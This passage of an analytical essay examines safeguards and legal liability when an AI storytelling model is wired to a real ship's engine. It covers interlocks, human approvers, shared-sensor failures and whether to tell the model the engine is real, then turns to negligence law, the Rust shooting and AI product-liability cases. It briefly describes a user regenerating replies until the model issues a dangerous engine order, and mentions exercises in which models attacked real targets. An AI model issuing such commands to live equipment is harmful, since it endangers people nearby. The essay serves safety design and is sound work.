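If the setting is wrong for just 1% of the lines, the expected number of movements almost doubles, from 10 to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9. Buying an interlock that misses 1% instead of 5% would reduce this only to about 12. Making sure the setting is never wrong would reduce it to 10 with the existing interlock.

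The better fix is to make the interlock independent of the setting. It should control only the real throttle and respond only to the real ropes, and the simulator can have its own virtual interlock. A false setting would then remove the approver but leave the interlock working, so 50 of the 1,000 misread orders would reach the engine.

Shared sensors cause a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose the interlock misses 5% of orders because its rope sensor wrongly reports that the ropes are off, and the approver's screen shows the same reading. The screen reassures him, so he passes 80% of those orders. The engine then moves 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40 times instead of 10. Yet his overall average could still be 20% if he passed about 17% of the other orders, so someone who tested each safeguard separately would find nothing wrong.

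The example also puts too much work on the interlock. HSE classes a safety system as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year. The ship's interlock faces 200 wrong orders, so it would qualify only if the million lines took two centuries. If structured commands cut the misreadings to 1 in 100,000, the approver would see only ten false orders, and the expected number of movements would fall to 0.1. (None of these totals includes orders that the director deliberately attaches for the sake of the plot.)

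### How separate is separate enough?

Chemical plants have the same problem. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511 covers safety systems in the process industries, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the British edition as good practice. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), from an industry group called The 61508 Association, explains why, under the standard, a plant's safety system is normally kept separate from its ordinary control system. The first reason it gives is to reduce "common cause, common mode and systematic failures".

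Its other reasons are more practical. People change control systems much more often than safety systems, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. A separate system is also easier to test, analyse and protect from intruders.

The two systems also have different purposes. According to HSE's *Functional safety*, designers normally build ordinary control systems "to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents". The ship's harness is built to produce a good story, which is an even weaker basis for trusting it to control the ropes.

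Separation applies to the whole path, including the sensors, the wiring, the computer that makes the decision and the device that carries it out. On the ship, the interlock would ideally have its own rope sensor, cable, small computer and fuel shutoff valve. If it shared the engine's throttle valve and that valve jammed open, the interlock could detect the danger but couldn't stop the engine.

The standard doesn't require complete separation. The 61508 Association describes designs that range from two physically separate systems to one computer that does both jobs, with certified products for each. Sharing may sometimes have advantages, but it can take much more work to show that the safety functions are still independent, and it increases the risk from hackers.

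Separate hardware isn't enough if the same person sets up both systems. The 61508 Association prefers separate engineers, documents and test procedures for each. This is expensive for a training ship with one technician, but if that technician sets up both systems and misunderstands how the ropes work, both will probably contain the same mistake.

Regular tests help catch what the design misses. HSE recommends periodic testing to reveal "dangerous undetected faults". A disabled interlock is one such fault, because nothing looks wrong until somebody needs it. Before each session, the technician could disconnect the throttle, leave the ropes on, send "full ahead" and check that the interlock blocks the command.

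### What official guidance covers

Nobody wrote these rules for a role-play connected to a real engine, and most of them aren't binding. CISA's advice is voluntary and meant for owners of critical infrastructure. It expects language models to work mainly in business networks, on data that has left the equipment, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines. Where AI does influence control directly, CISA advises caution because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". It also warns that adding AI to existing equipment "inevitably generates new failure states". A session marked as a simulation that controls a live throttle is one example, and CISA says owners should include such states in their safety procedures.

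CISA also wants the AI to have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. If the ship's director used the chief engineer's password, an investigator would find the director's order for full ahead logged under the chief engineer's name.

The shipping code is even newer. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), member states adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is not yet mandatory, but the IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains that governments will first share data on how the voluntary code works in practice.

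The code covers cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, so it probably wouldn't apply to the training ship. If it did, three of its provisions would matter most. First, IMO says that crew and remote operators should be able to "intervene and/or override the system, if required". Second, protective measures should allow for events that affect "more than one system at the same time" and should consist mainly of "independent mitigation layers", which is also the lesson of the false setting. Third, the use of software "should not go beyond what is provided for" in the document that describes the ship's operation. An owner who wanted a storytelling system to control the throttle would have to include that in the document and have somebody assess the risk, which might be enough to make the owner drop the idea.

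### Should the director know the truth?

The measures described so far work regardless of what the director's prompt says. The owner could also use the prompt to tell the director that the tool moves a real ship and that the ship is moored.

The best argument for telling the director that the engine is real is that some warnings arrive only as text. Suppose the cadet types that a friend is swimming under the stern. No rope sensor will detect the swimmer, and a director given only the story will probably write him into the chase. If the director has been told that the engine is real, it has a reason to stop and ask, as the engineer at the old telegraph might have done.

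But telling the model the truth only makes a bad order less likely, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed even on that. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real changed what it did in Anthropic's reruns, but in AISI's tests a similar statement about a person reportedly made no difference. A role-play prompt is also full of statements that aren't true, so if "the engine is real" appears next to "you are chasing a smuggler", the model may treat both as part of the plot. The statement that the engine is real belongs in the tool's description, well away from the story.

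Isolation's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the model concludes, but it can fail without anyone noticing. If the prompt says that nothing is real, that statement remains after isolation fails and can make the model more likely to continue. The false "simulation" setting could have the same effect if the harness used it to write the prompt. That one mistake would then remove the approver, the interlock and the director's own caution.

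A rule for the director is safer here than a description of the engine, as with internet access in the hacking exercises. The owner could write that the engine should be simulated, but that if anything suggests it is real, the director must treat it as real and stop. If the harness reads the key switch to decide what to tell the director, it should treat a missing reading as "live".

Suppose, for illustration, that the isolation fails in 1 session in 100. A director that treats everything as fictional orders full ahead in 70% of sessions, and one that follows the cautious rule does so in 10%. With isolation alone, the engine moves in 0.7% of sessions. With the cautious rule alone, it moves in 10%. With both, it moves in 0.1%, provided the rule doesn't depend on the same setting as the isolation.

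The cautious rule limits training in the simulator, though. Cadets may need to rehearse a reckless departure, and a director that treats every engine as real will keep refusing to start the simulated one. An owner also has to leave the rule out to test what the director would do without it. In sessions without the rule, isolation is the only safeguard against moving a real engine, so the technician should check it before the story begins.

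## Who is responsible if a role-play moves a real machine?

Suppose the safeguards fail, the ship snaps its ropes, and the collision injures somebody on the quay. Each person's responsibility depends on what they knew and what they could reasonably have done. The law recognises several degrees of fault between merely causing a movement and intending it. The details vary between countries, though English and American law share the main ideas.

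### Who knew what?

The easiest person to judge is a cadet who knows that the engine is live and uses the story as cover. He wants to wreck the ship, so he types that the smuggler must not reach the headland and waits for the captain's order. The model may never give that order, but he still intends the collision, just as someone who shoots at a distant person intends to hit them even if he will probably miss. He can also keep regenerating the reply. If each attempt has an 18% chance of producing "Full ahead.", ten attempts give him a 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%, chance of getting it at least once.

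The story does make his intention harder to prove, because an innocent player could have typed the same messages. Investigators would need other evidence, such as nine discarded replies or a message to a friend.

A cadet who really thinks it's a game is normally not at fault, unless he ignored something obvious, such as a lit lamp showing that the director had control of the engine. But if a shipmate with a grudge knows about the connection and invites the cadet to play, the shipmate may be guilty. Lawyers would call the cadet an innocent agent, a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime. In an English case from 1840, a mother gave a nurse poison and told her it was medicine for the mother's baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's young child gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, though neither the nurse nor the child knew it was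 poison.

In the crew case, the engineer who obeys the line could also be an innocent agent. The model couldn't be one, because the law treats software as a tool, and a person who uses a tool does the act himself.

The operator who connected the engine may have been reckless, meaning that he knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason. Suppose the technician had watched the director order full power in dozens of simulator sessions, and then connected the real engine with the ropes still on. He didn't want an accident, but he knew one was likely. If the danger had never occurred to him, he wouldn't be reckless in this sense, though he could still be negligent.

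Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require any awareness of the risk. It's the likeliest charge against the engine's owner, who perhaps never asked what the technician had connected. An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a test for it in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose from a New York pier while the man in charge of it was ashore. On his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

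B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss. Say an interlock for the ship costs £4,000, the chance of a collision without one is 2%, and a collision would cost £1 million. The expected loss is £20,000. An interlock that misses 5% of dangerous orders would prevent £19,000 of that, so the owner should have bought it. Courts rarely have figures this neat, and the formula is more a way of thinking than a calculation they perform.

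An owner can also be liable without any fault of his own. If the technician was his employee and was careless at work, the owner usually has to pay.

### A live round on a film set

The closest human parallel is the shooting on the set of the western *Rust* in New Mexico. On 21 October 2021, the actor Alec Baldwin was helping to set up a close-up of his revolver's barrel. The gun fired a live bullet, which killed the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins, and wounded the director, Joel Souza.

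According to a search warrant, the assistant director, David Halls, had called out "cold gun", meaning that the revolver held no live rounds. Like the ship's false "simulation" setting, this one wrong label led several people to relax at once. Halls later pleaded no contest to negligent use of a deadly weapon and received six months' probation.

In March 2024 a jury convicted the armourer, Hannah Gutierrez-Reed, of involuntary manslaughter but acquitted her of tampering with evidence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Rust’ armorer convicted of involuntary manslaughter in fatal shooting by Alec Baldwin* (2024) reported. She received the maximum sentence of 18 months. Prosecutors blamed her for unwittingly bringing live ammunition to the set and for failing to follow basic gun safety, according to Associated Press' *Movie armorer's conviction upheld in fatal ‘Rust’ set shooting by Alec Baldwin*.

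On the second day of Baldwin's trial, in July 2024, his lawyers presented evidence that the authorities had withheld material that might have helped him, and the judge dismissed the criminal charge. The dismissal had nothing to do with acting, and no jury decided whether he was to blame. He has always said that he didn't pull the trigger, while FBI tests found that the gun couldn't have fired otherwise.

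Gutierrez-Reed, the armourer, also asked for a dismissal or a new trial because of withheld evidence. According to ABC News' *Judge upholds dismissal of involuntary manslaughter charge against Alec Baldwin*, the same judge refused because her lawyers hadn't shown a reasonable possibility that the evidence would have changed the verdict.

Serge Svetnoy, the chief lighting technician, is suing Baldwin over his conduct. He says that the bullet narrowly missed him and that he has suffered trauma since. Los Angeles Times' *Civil case against Alec Baldwin, 'Rust' movie producers advances toward a trial* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a judge dropped the assault claim but let the claims of negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress continue. There was no evidence that Baldwin had meant to hurt anyone. But the judge wrote, in an order quoted in Outlook India's *Alec Baldwin To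 Face Civil Trial Over Alleged Negligence In Rust Shooting* (2026), that a reasonable jury could find that he "recklessly disregarded the probability" that pointing a gun towards someone, with his finger on the trigger, would cause distress.

The trial was due to start in October 2026. By late November it had moved to 8 March, according to *‘Rust’ Lighting Technician’s Attorneys Dispute Claims His Damages Are Minor* (2026), and the two sides were disputing whether Svetnoy's losses exceeded $35,000, the limit for a lower level of court.

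The ship's technician, like the armourer, has the job of keeping real danger out of a fiction, so "I didn't know it was live" is a poor defence for either of them. The cadet is less like Baldwin. Svetnoy's lawyer called Baldwin "the last line of defence", because he was holding something anyone would recognise as a gun. A keyboard doesn't look like a throttle, so a cadet has much less reason to check what it is connected to.

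### Is the director's line speech or part of a product?

The model's developer may never have heard of the ship. The usual claim against it would be that it supplied a defective product. In many legal systems, people injured by a dangerously defective product are entitled to compensation from its maker, and they don't always have to prove that the maker was careless. If the model called a tool that the owner hadn't offered it, and the dispatcher ran the call anyway, the developer and the dispatcher's programmer would probably each blame the other's software.

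An American developer might also argue that its model only produces text, which the First Amendment protects as speech. The makers of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, made this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024 for negligence and product liability, among other claims. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after becoming attached to the app's characters, particularly one inspired by *Game of Thrones*.

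The defendants relied on their users' right to receive speech. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, they compared the app's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which American courts have treated as protected. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on this ground. In her order of 21 May 2025, she wrote that resembling a protected medium wasn't enough, and that the defendants hadn't explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

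But she left open whether the output was speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she said only that she wasn't prepared to call it speech "at this stage", and that she let the company invoke its users' rights even though it wasn't one of the listeners.

Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* summarises the order as treating the app as a product if the alleged defect comes from its design, but not if it comes from ideas or expressions within the app. That distinction fits the ship well. A complaint that the chase was too exciting would be about expression, while a complaint that the parser sends every "full ahead" to the throttle would be about design. The design complaint would be just as strong if the words came from a weather report.

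The dispute over speech is about whether speech requires a speaker who means something. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because statistical methods generate it. It added that copyright law already denies protection to works without a human author. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued that courts have long applied the First Amendment to new technologies as fully as to the printing press, and that the order broke with this tradition.

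FIRE rightly points out that readers can learn from a text or enjoy it whatever produced it. In the screen case, a law against stories about reckless captains would restrict what the cadet may read. In the live case, the order goes to the engine's throttle and has no reader, so a right to receive speech doesn't help much. Disconnecting the throttle would leave every word of the story on the cadet's screen.

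No higher court resolved the question in Garcia's case. FIRE supported an immediate appeal, as did the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026) reported that the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. They didn't disclose the terms. A court filing quoted in Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* described a settlement "in principle", which still needed the court's approval. The 2025 order is therefore an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

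Later in 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection while it looked for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Someone injured on the quay might likewise win a lawsuit against a developer that could no longer pay the damages.

### What European law says about the software

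The European Union has answered the product question with its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products that come onto the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put it into national law, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its maker can be liable even if it wasn't careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. Information is not a product, so the directive doesn't apply to the content of an e-book. This distinction between software and information is similar to the one Judge Conway drew between design and expression.

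The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But if the technology is so complex that proving the defect or the link is excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that it is likely, and the court will then presume it. That could matter a great deal with a language model, since an injured person can't easily find out why it wrote a particular line.

Courts must also consider how a product can be expected to interact with other products connected to it. A developer that advertised its model for running machinery would therefore be in a weaker position than one that sold it for writing stories. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then puts it into service can count as its manufacturer. This might include the person who connected the model to the ship's engine.

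The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for professional purposes. In the ship example, an injured passer-by or the owner of a crushed private dinghy could claim, but a training ship's dented bow would probably not be covered. Negligence claims remain a matter for national law because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

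The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January.

The regulation excludes seagoing ships and the machinery on board, so it wouldn't cover the ship's engine. It would cover a motor winch on the quay, so several of its rules would apply if the owner connected the role-play to that instead. Connecting another device to the winch must not create a hazardous situation. Control systems that develop their own behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, though it's debatable whether a language model whose weights no longer change develops its own behaviour. Software that performs a safety function and reaches the market separately can count as a safety component, like a physical guard.

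Here too, someone who substantially modifies a machine can become its legal manufacturer, even if the change is purely digital. The original maker must not have planned the change, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Connecting a storyteller to a winch could well qualify. The technician would then have to assess the risks and show that the altered winch met the requirements before the cadet typed anything.

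### Is there a gap in responsibility?

Sometimes nobody intends the movement, and everyone involved has done roughly what they should. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in these cases. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't fully predict its behaviour, so it would be unfair to blame them. The machine isn't a suitable target for blame either. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, concluding that neither the programmer, the commander nor the weapon could fairly be held responsible.

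In the ship case, the argument would be that nobody chose the line. The cadet asked for a chase, the developer trained a general-purpose model, the technician connected a parser, and random sampling produced "Full ahead." instead of "Half ahead."

One reply is that connecting the wire was a choice. The technician couldn't predict which line would come up, but he could predict that a story about a chase at sea would sooner or later include an order for speed. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is responsible even if he can't know which child will pick it up. The two sides disagree about whether a responsible person must be able to foresee the exact event or only the kind of harm. Courts usually ask something closer to the second, and under that standard the technician and the owner have no excuse. It seems the right standard, since requiring foresight of the exact event would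 make almost nobody responsible for what a language model does and would also excuse much ordinary carelessness.

The reply is weaker when the choice was careful. Suppose the owner bought the £4,000 interlock, which cut the expected loss to £1,000. By Hand's test, he had no duty to spend another £4,000 on a second one. If the interlock fails and the ship hits the quay, he wasn't negligent, and perhaps nobody was.

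Responsibility can also be divided among several people, each with a small share. A programmer writes the parser for a simulator, a technician joins two networks a year later, and a third person leaves the key switch on. None of them decided to connect a story to an engine. Similarly, nobody had decided to connect the models to real targets in the hacking exercises of 2026.

There can be accidents for which nobody deserves much blame. The injured person can still be compensated, because the law can make the manufacturer or the owner pay without proof of fault, and insurance can spread the cost. But compensation doesn't give people anyone to condemn. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and he worries that people will fill it by blaming someone who doesn't deserve it.

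Accidents that were nobody's fault happened long before language models. A hidden flaw in a steel cable can kill someone even though its maker, inspector and user were all careful. But now a company can suggest that something that writes in the first person is to blame, as Air Canada did, unsuccessfully, with its chatbot. The ship's owner would find that defence even harder to make, because he would have to explain why he let a model that was writing a story control the engine.
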